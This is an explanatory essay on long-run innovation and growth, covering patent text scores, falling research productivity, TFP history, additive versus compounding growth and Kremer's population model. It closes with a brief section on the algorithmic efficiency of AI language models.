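A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, now usually 20 years, in return for a public description of how it works. American patents form a nearly complete record of invention since 1836. Like a count of scientific papers, a simple count of patents ignores importance, so the telephone counts no more than a trivial gadget. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, identified the important patents by comparing each patent's wording with that of earlier and later ones.

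Citations would not have been a reliable measure over such a long period, and neither would the disruption index, which depends on them. The patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947, so the first recorded citation of Bell's 1876 telephone patent dates from 1956. Kelly and colleagues found that it had 10 citations by 2018. A patent granted to a five-year-old in 2002 for a method of swinging on a swing had 11, some from patents on DNA-binding proteins.

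### How the text score works

The method first gives each word in a patent a weight:

weight = (word's share of the patent's text) × log(earlier patents / (1 + earlier patents that contain the word)).

A word gets a high weight if the patent uses it often and few earlier patents used it. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". A standard weighting would treat the phrase as common because it counts patents from all years, including the tens of thousands of later ones that use it.

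The similarity of two patents runs from 0, if they share no words, to 1, if they use the same words in the same proportions. (It is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights.) A patent's score is then

score = total similarity to patents filed in the next 10 years / total similarity to patents filed in the previous 5 years.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Tesla's patent has a total similarity of 20 to earlier patents and 100 to later ones. Its score is 100 divided by 20, or 5. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system might have totals of 300 and 330, for a score of 1.1, because it resembles many later patents but almost as many earlier ones.

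Kelly and colleagues subtract from each patent's score the average score of all patents issued in the same year, because language changes and the number of patents grows. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its adjusted score is in the top 10 percent for the whole period from 1840 to 2010.

As a test, they compiled a list of about 250 historically important patents. On average, these ranked above 74 percent of all patents by text score, but above only 54 percent by citations. After adjustment for differences between years, the figures were 78 and 75 percent, so the text score's main advantage is in comparing patents from distant periods. It still badly underrates some important patents, with Morse code and pasteurisation ranking in the bottom fifth.

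### Three waves of breakthroughs

The number of breakthrough patents per person peaked three times.

| Wave | Main technologies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1880 | Electricity, telephones, railways | Bell's telephone, electric lamps |
| 1920–1935 | Chemicals, plastics, manufacturing | PVC, nylon |
| From 1985 | Computing, genetics, telecommunications | Computer networks, a method for copying DNA |

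Important patents also appeared between the peaks. *Which revolution is more historic*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, lists the mechanical calculator in 1888 and the airplane in 1906. Robert Noyce's 1961 microchip patent has one of the highest scores and came more than 20 years before the wave of computing patents that depended on it.

Productivity tended to grow faster after breakthroughs became more common. In data from 1948 onward, TFP grew about 0.5 percentage points a year faster, with some delay, after the index rose by one standard deviation. In data for 1889 to 1957, output per hour grew 1.5 to 2 points faster. These are correlations, but they suggest that the score measures more than fashions in wording.

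The third wave is the hardest to interpret. Total patents per person also rose sharply after 1980, and Kelly and colleagues warn that a rush to patent software would make earlier software patents look influential. The adjusted scores also subtract each year's average, so they would stay the same if every patent issued in a given year became more trivial by the same amount. The waves therefore show when patents that stood out from their contemporaries were common, but not whether the typical patent got better or worse.

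### Research productivity inside firms

Bloom and colleagues supplemented their case studies with data on publicly traded American companies. They compared each company's growth, for example in sales or employment, with its effective number of researchers. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the sample, by about 10 percent a year on average, a rate that halves it about every seven years. They regard these data as weaker than the case studies, but included them because chips, crops and medicines may not be typical.

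The decline within listed companies is about twice as fast as in the whole economy. One likely reason is that companies often go public while growing quickly, then slow down as they mature. Figures for the whole economy also include the younger firms that replace them. Some of this decline is probably ordinary ageing, which would occur even if ideas were not getting harder to find.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracks all non-farm American patenting firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. It links patent records to confidential census data on each firm's sales, staff and research spending. The panel covers 85 to 89 percent of patents with an American owner, compared with 55 to 63 percent for listed companies alone.

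Inflation-adjusted research spending in their data rose 2.9-fold between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. This is the same pattern that Bloom and colleagues found. But patents rose even faster than spending, and firms obtained about 1.5 times as many patents per research dollar at the end as at the start. Citations from other firms per dollar also rose, then flattened in the last decade. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, fell back, and ended above their starting level. (Fort and colleagues use a stricter definition of a breakthrough, the top 5 percent.)

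Patents per research dollar fell at listed companies. The choice of companies therefore explains some of the disagreement. Between the late 1970s and the 2010s, manufacturers' share of patents fell from 78 to 30 percent and their share of breakthroughs fell from 73 to 12 percent, so a sample of listed manufacturers now leaves out most American inventions.

The 1.5-fold rise has its own sampling problem, because the set of firms is much broader at the end than at the start. The figure covers only firms that reported research spending in government surveys, and until 1992 those surveys concentrated on manufacturers already known to do research.

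Fort and colleagues also examined what happened when a particular firm increased its research. Doubling a firm's accumulated research spending was associated with about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 40 percent more in 2012–16. Research still had diminishing returns within each firm, but they had become milder. The comparison does not prove that research caused the extra patents, since a promising new market could lead a firm to both spend and patent more.

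In their third test, they check whether patenting fell in general after allowing for each firm's research. They report a clear decline in only two of the test's 18 versions, although one of those is the most obvious version, which compares patents with research spending. The results are hard to interpret because the estimated effect of research changes over time, which makes the general trend depend on the unit of spending. The trend could look different in thousands of dollars than in dollars. The count of patents per dollar is cruder but easier to understand.

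### The link from patents to growth

Fort and colleagues found that firms' gains from fast-growing patent portfolios have not weakened, which suggests that patents have not become less useful. In 1977–82, a firm whose patent stock grew by an extra 10 percentage points over five years had sales per worker that grew by an extra 1.2 points. In 2012–17, the figure was 3.7 points.

The link is much weaker in a second analysis, which looks at total sales and adjusts for changes in employment. The same 10 points of patent growth was associated with 0.2 points of extra sales growth in the first period and 0.6 in the last. The table uses this analysis to break down the sales growth of patenting firms. All figures are percentages over five years, and some rows do not add up because of rounding.

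| Period | Sales growth | Predicted by patents | Predicted by employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents predict just over a quarter of total growth across the four decades. Their contribution held up after 2007, while the figure in the last column turned negative. This contrast is the basis for the claim that growth, rather than ideas, has become harder to find.

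That claim depends heavily on the starting point. The figures in the last column were far lower in 1977–82, a period with two recessions, than they have been since. Part of the 1987–92 peak arose because the census began to cover finance in 1992. In the analysis of sales per worker, growth unrelated to patents ended close to where it started. The evidence therefore shows a decline from the early 1990s, not over the full 45 years.

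The 2025 version of the study estimated each patent's value from how the owner's share price moved when the patent office granted it. The result was less favourable. Fort and colleagues found that returns had fallen, since a given percentage increase in research went with a smaller increase in patent value than before. The 2026 version leaves out share-price values. An essay in the magazine Asterisk goes further than the 2025 version and reports that the average patent lost value. The essay also describes a threefold rise in breakthroughs per research dollar, whereas the 2026 version emphasises the surge and later fall.

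Share prices reflect what investors expect a patent to earn, so a decline could mean that inventions have become less useful or that firms find it harder to profit from them. The newer version has the clear advantage of extending the analysis of growth from listed companies to all patenting firms.

### What counts as an idea

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement, while Fort and colleagues count each patent as one idea, so both can be right about their own measure. In the law of motion, if A is the number of patents ever granted and lambda is 1, new patents per unit of effort are proportional to A^(1 − beta). The number of American patents ever granted grew about 2.1-fold between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s. Patents per unit of effort would also have grown 2.1-fold if beta were zero, and would have stayed constant if beta were one. They actually grew 1.5-fold,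 which implies a beta of about 0.5, or less if effort is counted in researchers, whose pay rose faster than prices.

However, the choice between absolute and percentage gains explains only a small part of the disagreement. Per research dollar, percentage growth in the stock of patents fell by about 30 percent (1.5/2.1 ≈ 0.7), while growth in sales per worker fell by about two thirds. So the economy now gets less growth from the same percentage increase in patents. The cause could be the patents themselves or what happens to them afterward.

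Changes in law and business strategy have probably made the average patent less meaningful. In 1982 Congress created a specialised appeals court that was more favourable to patent owners, and later rulings made software and business methods easier to patent. In *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (2001), Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis found that American chip companies roughly doubled their patents per research dollar in the decade after 1982. Managers said they wanted large portfolios to bargain with rivals. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold fall in research productivity in the same industry, so a rising patent count need not mean that technical progress has become easier.

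Fort and colleagues anticipate this objection. They exclude citations by a patent's own owner, and their statistical model allows for changes that affect all firms equally, but a ruling on software helps some firms far more than others. They also argue that worthless patents would have weakened the link between patenting and growth. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that patents have become pure paperwork, but a patent that keeps competitors out can raise its owner's sales even if it contains little new.

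Research can be profitable for each firm while adding little to total output if new products mostly take customers from rivals' existing products. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that American manufacturers' returns to research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but also that the results of research became obsolete faster and technological rivalry increased.

### When better firms don't grow

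An economy's productivity is an average of its firms' productivity, weighted by their size. It rises when firms improve and when more productive firms expand at the expense of less productive ones. Economists call the tendency of resources to go to the most productive firms allocative efficiency. Suppose one firm produces 100 units per hour of labor and employs 30 percent of workers, while another produces 200 and employs 70 percent. The average is 170. If new ideas make both firms 10 percent more productive and their shares of workers don't change, the average also rises 10 percent, to 187. If the better firm's share falls to 60 percent at the same time, the average rises only 3.5 percent, to 176, so the economy gains about a third as much from the same ideas.

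Using American census data, Ryan Decker and co-authors found in 2017 that the average firm's productivity kept growing at its earlier rate, but less productive firms gained market share, according to Asterisk. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates used a model of competition to compare possible causes of declining business dynamism, including taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm. They attributed almost all the decline to a lower chance that lagging firms would catch up with the leader in their industry.

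These findings describe different problems, although Asterisk treats them as two views of the same one. In Decker's account, productive firms win too few customers. In the model used by Akcigit and Ates, the leaders are the more productive firms, and they have less reason to innovate when no rival is close behind. This weaker incentive should eventually reduce the number of ideas as well, which fits poorly with rising patents per research dollar. Fort and colleagues suggest a version that fits better, in which firms may still invent as much as before but have become better at stopping others from using their inventions.

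Inventors may also be working at the wrong firms. The Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) reports that inventors increasingly work for established companies, where their patents receive fewer citations than those of inventors at younger firms.

Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, found that productivity growth in manufacturing fell among both leading and lagging firms. This is strong evidence that lagging firms alone did not cause the slowdown, although only in manufacturing, which now produces less than a third of patents.

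Poor allocation also can't explain why each doubling of chip density took more research, because the density of the most advanced chips does not depend on which company has the largest market share. By contrast, Asterisk points out that farmers may not buy better seed, in which case crop yields would understate what breeders had achieved. Even so, falling allocative efficiency may well have reduced growth in recent decades.

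### Less able recruits

Research productivity can also fall because of who becomes a researcher. Fort and colleagues cite *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns to Research*, a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu in which people choose between research and production according to their relative skills. Those best suited to research go into it first, so as research expands, it draws in people with less talent for it and average output per researcher falls.

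Suppose the 100 most suitable people make 10 discoveries each and the next 100 make 6 each. Hiring the second group raises total discoveries from 1,000 to 1,600 but lowers the average from 10 to 8, even though discoveries are no harder to make. In the law of motion, this is a lambda of about 0.7, and beta could still be zero. The decline also ends once the share of people in research stops rising, because average talent then stops falling.

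Bloom and colleagues' use of wages corrects for part of this. But if competition for talent raises researchers' pay relative to that of other graduates, their measure counts the higher pay as more research.

Declining talent is unlikely to explain most of the fall. Research spending in Fort and colleagues' data nearly tripled, yet growth in sales per worker did not rise. Declining talent alone could account for that only if the additional researchers contributed almost nothing.

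## Productivity of whole economies

National output covers every firm and technology, including industries that did not exist a few decades ago. The table shows yearly growth in output per person, adjusted for inflation. The figures up to 1998 come from Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001), a collection of historical estimates, and the last row is an approximation from official statistics.

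| Period | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 1.3% | |
| 1870–1913 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 1973–1998 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 1998–2025 | about 1.0% | about 1.5% |

British output per person is now about 14 times its level in 1820, and American output per person about 17 times its level in 1870. Output per person has clearly compounded. In the United States, the yearly gain in dollars was more than ten times as large in the 1990s as in the 1870s, and the growth rate was fairly steady. British growth was slow while Britain led the world in technology, and fastest after 1950, when it was catching up with American methods.

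Total factor productivity (TFP) has grown less steadily. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, gives these figures for the United States in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016).

| Period | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.46% |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

The official series for private business, which is not quite comparable, grew by roughly 0.7 percent a year from 2014 to 2024. Output per hour grew faster, by about 2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and 2025, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019.

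### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was special because its main inventions changed nearly every part of daily life, and most of those changes could happen only once. For example, later inventions can improve plumbing, but most households had already stopped carrying water by 1970. In 1870 almost no American home had electric light or an indoor toilet. By 1940 about four in five had electricity, and by 1970 nearly all had both. Cars and tractors replaced horses. Clean water and new medicines ended most deaths in infancy. Women moved from hauling water and washing clothes by hand into paid work.

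In Gordon's account, computers changed a narrower part of life than earlier inventions had, mainly communication, entertainment and office work. Their effect on productivity shows up in 1994–2004, when growth picked up, but only to little more than half its 1920–70 rate and for a fifth as long. Gordon expected output per person to grow by only 0.8 percent a year from 2015 to 2040, partly because of an ageing population and stalled progress in education, which are separate from invention.

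American output per person grew by about 1.7 percent a year between 2014 and 2025, roughly twice the 0.8 percent he forecast. Falling unemployment contributed to this growth in the early years. The forecast has 15 years left to run, but growth would have to be close to zero over that period for the average to fall to 0.8 percent.

The history is more convincing than the forecast. Total factor productivity grew more than three times as fast in 1920–70 as in the periods before and after. But a list of past inventions cannot show that no comparable group will follow, and a list made in 1870 would have left out most of what came next.

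Another suggested explanation for the slowdown after 1970 is that statistics miss the benefits of digital products, many of which are free. Chad Syverson tested this in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). He calculated that the slowdown since 2004 had reduced annual US output by at least $3 trillion by 2015, far more than existing estimates of the internet's unmeasured value. Productivity growth also slowed in dozens of other countries, and it did not slow more in those that used digital technology heavily. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if statistics miss more now than they used to, and they also missed much of the benefit of earlier inventions such as the electric lamp.

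A second explanation is that general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which people use and improve across much of the economy, can take decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American factories. Many owners first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The economist Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the big gains came in the 1920s, once each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory around the flow of work.

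The delay explanation fits the 1970s and 1980s well, when computers were spreading but productivity growth was slow. It fits later years less well, because about 2011, forty years after the first microprocessor, was the middle of the slowest decade in Gordon's table.

Policy is a third candidate, and comparisons between countries support it better than American data do. With American TFP in 1947 set at 100, TFP in what is now the euro area rose by 3.7 points a year until 1990 but only 1.6 points a year from 1991 to 2019, according to Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*. Japan's yearly gain fell from 2.9 to 1.2 points, while Denmark's stayed at 2.6 and Sweden's rose from 2.2 to 2.8. All these countries could use the same new ideas, so a shortage of ideas cannot explain why some slowed and others did not. The euro area and Japan slowed partly because they had finished catching up with the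 United States, but their yearly gains then fell below the American one. These comparisons don't explain why growth slowed in the United States itself, which Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes to market conditions there.

### Twenty-three times the effort

The slowdown in TFP growth accounts for only a small part of the fall in American research productivity. Bloom and colleagues compared average TFP growth in each decade with research effort, which here includes spending on software and creative works such as books and films as well as research. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the years after 2000, or 4.3 percent a year. Research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year, with rising effort contributing a factor of 23 and slower growth a factor of less than 2.

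Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s because TFP growth recovered by more than research effort rose. Over the whole period, however, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

Two simple calculations give beta from these numbers, with lambda set to 1 and TFP growth at about 1.5 percent a year. Treating growth as steady gives 4.3/1.5, or 2.9. Including the slowdown gives 5.1/1.5, or 3.4, the figure in the working paper. The published version has 3.1.

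With a beta of 3, each doubling of TFP multiplies the effort needed for the same percentage growth by 8 (2^3). With a beta of 3.1, the factor is 8.6.

Research productivity could fall in each field and still hold up for the whole economy if people keep opening new fields. Studies of single technologies cannot rule this out, which is why the national figures matter.

Bloom and colleagues answer by considering the extreme case of this idea, in which no product can be improved and all growth comes from adding new kinds of product. A constant number of researchers could then sustain constant growth only by expanding the range of products by the same percentage each year. If they did, TFP growth would rise and fall with the total number of researchers. Instead, the number of researchers rose 23-fold and growth slowed. Growth would have been lower without new product lines, but they did not arrive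 fast enough to stop research productivity from falling.

Models that several economists published in the late 1990s offer a hopeful explanation. In these models, each product keeps improving at a constant rate with a constant research team, but the number of products grows along with the number of researchers. Total research effort can then rise sharply without growth speeding up, because each team stays the same size. That would explain the national figures but not the case studies of chips and corn, where research on a single product rose many times over while its percentage growth stayed flat or fell.

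### Whether TFP can measure innovation

Both the measured slowdown and the answer about new products depend on total factor productivity (TFP). Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that economists should never use TFP to measure innovation. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, yields of the four crops that Bloom's team studied rose by 16 percent, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its output per person had doubled.

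New products can even lower measured output. Sales of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* counted towards national output, but Wikipedia, which has far more articles and readers, has hardly any revenue. Guzey and colleagues point out that Google, whose search engine is free, employs more graduates of Harvard and MIT than any other company. If talented people move to work whose value the statistics miss, research will look less productive than it is.

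Bloom and colleagues replied that the critique contained no forceful argument against their main point, that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They asked whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. That is a good answer about chips, but it does not defend TFP.

A better defence is that the error would have to be very large to account for the whole decline. Measured research productivity has fallen 41-fold. If it had really stayed constant, true TFP growth would now be 41 times the measured rate, or about 41 percent a year instead of 1 percent. No plausible value for search engines and free encyclopaedias comes near that. A smaller error would still change the size of the effect. If true growth had been 2.5 percent a year throughout instead of 1.5, beta would be 4.3/2.5, or 1.7, and each doubling of technology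 would require about three times the effort instead of eight.

The critique makes the figure of 3 much less certain but doesn't overturn the direction of the result. Recessions and misallocation also make TFP a poor guide to any single decade or country. Romer, whose 1990 model had constant research productivity, now accepts the direction too. In a 2018 interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, he agreed with Charles I. Jones that the model needs some kind of diminishing returns.

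### Additive growth

Guzey and colleagues also noticed that American TFP since 1950 looks more like a straight line than an exponential curve. Philippon built a growth model on that pattern. In his data, TFP starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.0245 every year. The last column of the table shows what TFP would have been if it had kept growing by 2.45 percent a year instead.

| Year | Additive level | Percentage growth | Compounding level |
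|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| 1967 | 1.49 | 1.6% | 1.62 |
| 1987 | 1.98 | 1.2% | 2.63 |
| 2007 | 2.47 | 1.0% | 4.27 |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 0.9% | 5.71 |

On this view, productivity kept rising by the same amount each year after 1970, and its percentage growth rate fell only because that amount was being divided by a higher level, as happened with corn.

If TFP grows additively, output per hour still rises by a larger amount each year, because businesses invest more as technology improves. Its percentage growth, however, slowly falls towards zero. If capital keeps pace with output and receives a third of income, output per hour is proportional to TFP^1.5, so doubling TFP multiplies output per hour by 2.8. Philippon projects that, with a constant population, American output in 2060 would be 1.59 times its 2020 level. The compounding model gives twice the 2020 level, with a much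 wider range of error.

A straight line and a gentle exponential look alike over a few decades, so Philippon compared their forecasts. He first fitted both to TFP data from 1947–83 and extended them to 2019. The additive forecast stayed close to actual TFP, while the compounding one ended far above it. He then repeated the test year by year over a longer period, estimating the trend only from data available at the time and giving recent years more weight. The table shows the typical error as a share of the average level of TFP.

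| Forecast | Additive | Compounding |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 10 years ahead, 1890–2019 | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| United States, 20 years ahead, 1890–2019 | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| 23 countries, 10 years ahead, 1890–2019 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| 23 countries, 10 years ahead, 1950–2019 | 10.2% | 16.2% |

The additive model had the smaller error in all 23 countries. It also described Taiwan, where TFP grew about fivefold after 1955. But the international evidence is weaker than it looks, because poorer countries usually slow down as they catch up with the leaders, which favors a model with falling percentage growth whatever happens at the frontier. The American comparison matters most, and there the two models' ten-year errors differ by only about a quarter.

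The slope of the linear trend also changes over time. If the American trend of 1890–1933 had always held, TFP would have been zero in 1831. Philippon finds one American break, around 1930, when the yearly gain more than tripled, close to the period when electric power transformed factories. For earlier years he uses British income per person to estimate TFP, and finds breaks around 1650 and 1830. The yearly gain rose about fourfold at the 1830 break. The British estimates are rough because there are no good figures for hours worked, and people may simply have been working more after 1650.

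In his full model, growth is therefore additive for long stretches, but each year there is a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of a break, when a new general-purpose technology resets the yearly gain. The size of the new gain depends on the level technology has already reached, so growth over many centuries can still look roughly exponential. Computers have not yet produced a break. Forecasters can usually ignore breaks over the next 20 years but not over the next 200, and three breaks are too few to estimate how often they come or how large they are.

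### How much the evidence favours a straight line

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) made the comparison more formal. They let the trend in each model drift over time, made ten-year forecasts of American TFP from data for 1890 to 2022, and scored each model by the probability it had given to the actual outcome. They started with a 10 percent probability that growth was additive. That probability barely changed until about 1970, then rose close to 100 percent, with a brief dip in the 2000s.

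Since 1992 a regular survey has asked professional forecasters for ten-year predictions of American productivity growth. Converted into TFP, their predictions matched the additive model much better than the compounding one, although most growth theory assumes compounding. The additive model was more accurate than the forecasters, especially between 2010 and 2020.

The main objection to the additive model is that its treatment of random shocks improves its fit for reasons unrelated to the shape of the trend. In the usual compounding model, a typical shock is a fixed percentage of total factor productivity (TFP), so shocks should get larger in absolute terms as TFP rises. But American growth became less volatile in the 1980s. An additive model with shocks of constant size fits this change better because those shocks shrink as a percentage of TFP as it rises.

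*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared simple versions of the two models on American data since 1954 and found the data about 50 times as probable under additive growth as under the other model. When both models allowed the shocks to shrink over time, the ratio dropped to 1.56. Someone who began at even odds would then give additive growth a probability of only 61 percent.

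Callum Jones and his two co-authors tried a similar correction. They let the size of shocks change up to three times in each model, and the additive model still ended with a probability near 100 percent. They scored forecasts ten years ahead, rather than one year ahead as in the post, so errors in the trend had time to build up and become easier to see. But successive ten-year forecasts share nine of their ten years, so a single long stretch of disappointing growth counts against the compounding model repeatedly. They reduced the weight of each score to a quarter, partly to avoid false precision, which helps but does not make the forecasts independent.

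The choice of period also matters. Callum Jones and colleagues found that the data for 1909 to 1949, which Robert Solow used in his 1957 study of productivity, cannot distinguish additive from compounding growth. For the long British series, the LessWrong post gave both models the same three breaks and found that compounding fitted far better. It calculated a ratio of 3,742 to 1 but treated that figure as too extreme to trust. The February version of the paper by Jones and colleagues reported strong evidence of additive growth across countries and periods. The abstract of a later 2026 version makes that claim only for the United States and calls growth there "conditionally additive".

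American TFP appears to have grown roughly additively since about 1930. Steady compounding at the early post-war rate seems to be ruled out, but compounding at a rate that drifts down is still hard to exclude. Growth could also follow one of the many curves between a straight line and an exponential.

None of this shows that ideas have stopped getting harder to find. In the law of motion, additive growth means a beta of 1 only if research effort is constant, and American effort has multiplied. Suppose effort grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2019, a 22-fold rise, while TFP rose 2.76-fold by equal yearly steps. Then beta has to satisfy

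2.76^(beta − 1) = 22,

which gives a beta of about 4. Bloom and colleagues made the same point in their reply to Guzey. If even a straight line takes exponentially growing research, an exponential curve must take more.

### Growth from sources that run out

The straight line in Philippon's additive model of TFP includes the effect of better-educated workers. When he removes that effect, the yearly gain in TFP shrinks slightly over time. If education levels stop rising, TFP may therefore grow more slowly than the line implies.

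Charles I. Jones estimated how much of American growth since the 1950s came from changes of this kind. Output per person grew by about 2 percent a year, and he divides that growth as follows.

| Source | Percentage points a year | Why it cannot continue for ever |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | People can spend only so many years in school |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
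| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The same |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 | At best, no talent goes to waste |
| A growing population | 0.3 | Continues only while the population grows |

The last three rows make up TFP growth of 1.3 percent a year. (Jones measures TFP as an increase in the effectiveness of workers, which makes it grow about 1.5 times as fast as the usual measure. Gains from automation are in there too, without a row of their own.)

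Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, a little under one year per decade. Each extra year raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent, so the increase in schooling raised output per worker by about 5 percent a decade, or 0.5 percent a year. This source of growth has already weakened, because the shares of young Americans who finish high school and college have levelled off since the 1990s. The share of the population in work rose from 55 to 62 percent but is now nearer 60.

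The figure for talent comes from research on falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. In 1960, barriers kept many gifted people out of professions that suited them. Removing each barrier produces a one-time increase in output.

The contribution of research is the least certain part. Jones calculates that new ideas contributed 1 percentage point of growth, then assumes that each 1 percent increase in researchers raises the level of technology by a third of a percent. With the labour force growing by 1 percent a year, population growth accounts for a third of a point, and he assigns the rest to the rising share of people in research. If the response were a half of a percent instead of a third, population growth and the rising research share would contribute half a point each. Temporary sources would still account for about three quarters of all growth.

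Once those sources are exhausted, population growth is the only remaining source of growth in income per person. If the labour force grew by 1 percent a year, income per person would grow by about 0.3 percent a year and take some 230 years to double. If the population stopped growing, income growth would gradually fall towards zero.

It is unclear how soon that will happen, because the share of people in research is still small and has more room to grow than schooling does. If 1 percent of workers did research and that share grew by 2 percent a year, it would take 230 years to reach 100 percent. Ideas also cross borders, so the relevant workforce is the world's. Jones points to talented people in China and India, and to women everywhere, who have had little chance to become inventors. His accounting is therefore better evidence that past growth drew on temporary sources than that those sources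 will soon run out. Gordon based a similar warning on a list of inventions, but Jones's argument doesn't require judging which inventions were great.

### When growth was accelerating

Population growth also explains why the very long record differs so much from the last 150 years. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Michael Kremer (1993) studied estimates of world population going back a million years and found that, for most of history, the population grew faster when it was larger. In 1800 there were about 900 million people, and their number grew by roughly half a percent a year. By 1960 there were 3 billion, and growth had reached 2 percent a year.

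Kremer's explanation has two parts. More people have more ideas, and ideas are nonrival, so technology grows faster in a larger population. Before modern times, better technology also led to more people rather than richer ones, since families grew until income per person was back near subsistence. If P is population and growth in technology is proportional to P, then

(1/P)(dP/dt) = c × P,

where c is a constant. The solution is the accelerating curve from the first section, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

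Diminishing returns weaken this loop between population and technology but do not necessarily stop growth from accelerating. If land's share of income is a and income per person stays at subsistence, population P is proportional to A^(1/a), where A is the level of technology. With lambda at 1, the growth rate of technology is then proportional to P^(1 − a × beta), where beta measures how strongly returns diminish. If land's share is one third, growth accelerates when beta is below 3. Some modern estimates put beta at 3, which would make growth exponential, with a constant rate.

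Kremer tested whether larger populations produce more technology by comparing regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. If so, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reached the others, and they had. Around 1500, Eurasia and Africa supported about 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia less than 0.03. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population had died out. The ranking fits the prediction well, but it covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

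In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a 2020 study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a model of this type, with random shocks, to estimates of world output over 12,000 years. The model's middle path reaches infinite output in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the model must fail at some point, since the earth's resources are finite, and noted that recent growth had already been slower than the model predicted.

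The ancient data are a serious weakness, because nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC and the published figures are partly guesses that assume smooth change between a few points. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the record fits a different account about as well, in which growth was slow for thousands of years and then jumped with the Industrial Revolution. In that case growth rose in a few large breaks, and there is no steady acceleration to extend into the future.

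The acceleration ended because richer people began to have fewer children. Fertility fell first in parts of Europe during the nineteenth century, and then almost everywhere. World population growth peaked at just over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and is now below 0.9 percent. If Kremer's relationship still held, a population of more than 8 billion would be growing by over 5 percent a year. Better technology now mostly raises income instead of producing more people to do research. Research effort has grown faster than population mainly because a larger share of people work in research.

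## Efficiency of AI software

Artificial intelligence could restore Kremer's loop between technology and population in another form, because AI systems that can do research add to the effort that improves AI. AI software has a much shorter record than lamps or crops, but it has improved very quickly.

### How algorithmic efficiency is measured

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Most of that learning happens in pretraining, a long computation on huge amounts of writing. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If engineers reach the same loss with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

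Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut by a factor of 700 the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss. The time fell about 2.5-fold a year, halving about every nine months.

Other estimates differ widely. The table includes estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues and by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and the sixfold estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and co-authors, 2025).

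| Performance held fixed | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Loss of small language models | 1.5-fold |
| Accuracy at recognising images | 2.5-fold |
| Score on graduate-level science questions, counting the computation to run the model | 3.2-fold |
| Overall capability, all stages of training | 3.5-fold, 6-fold or 10-fold |

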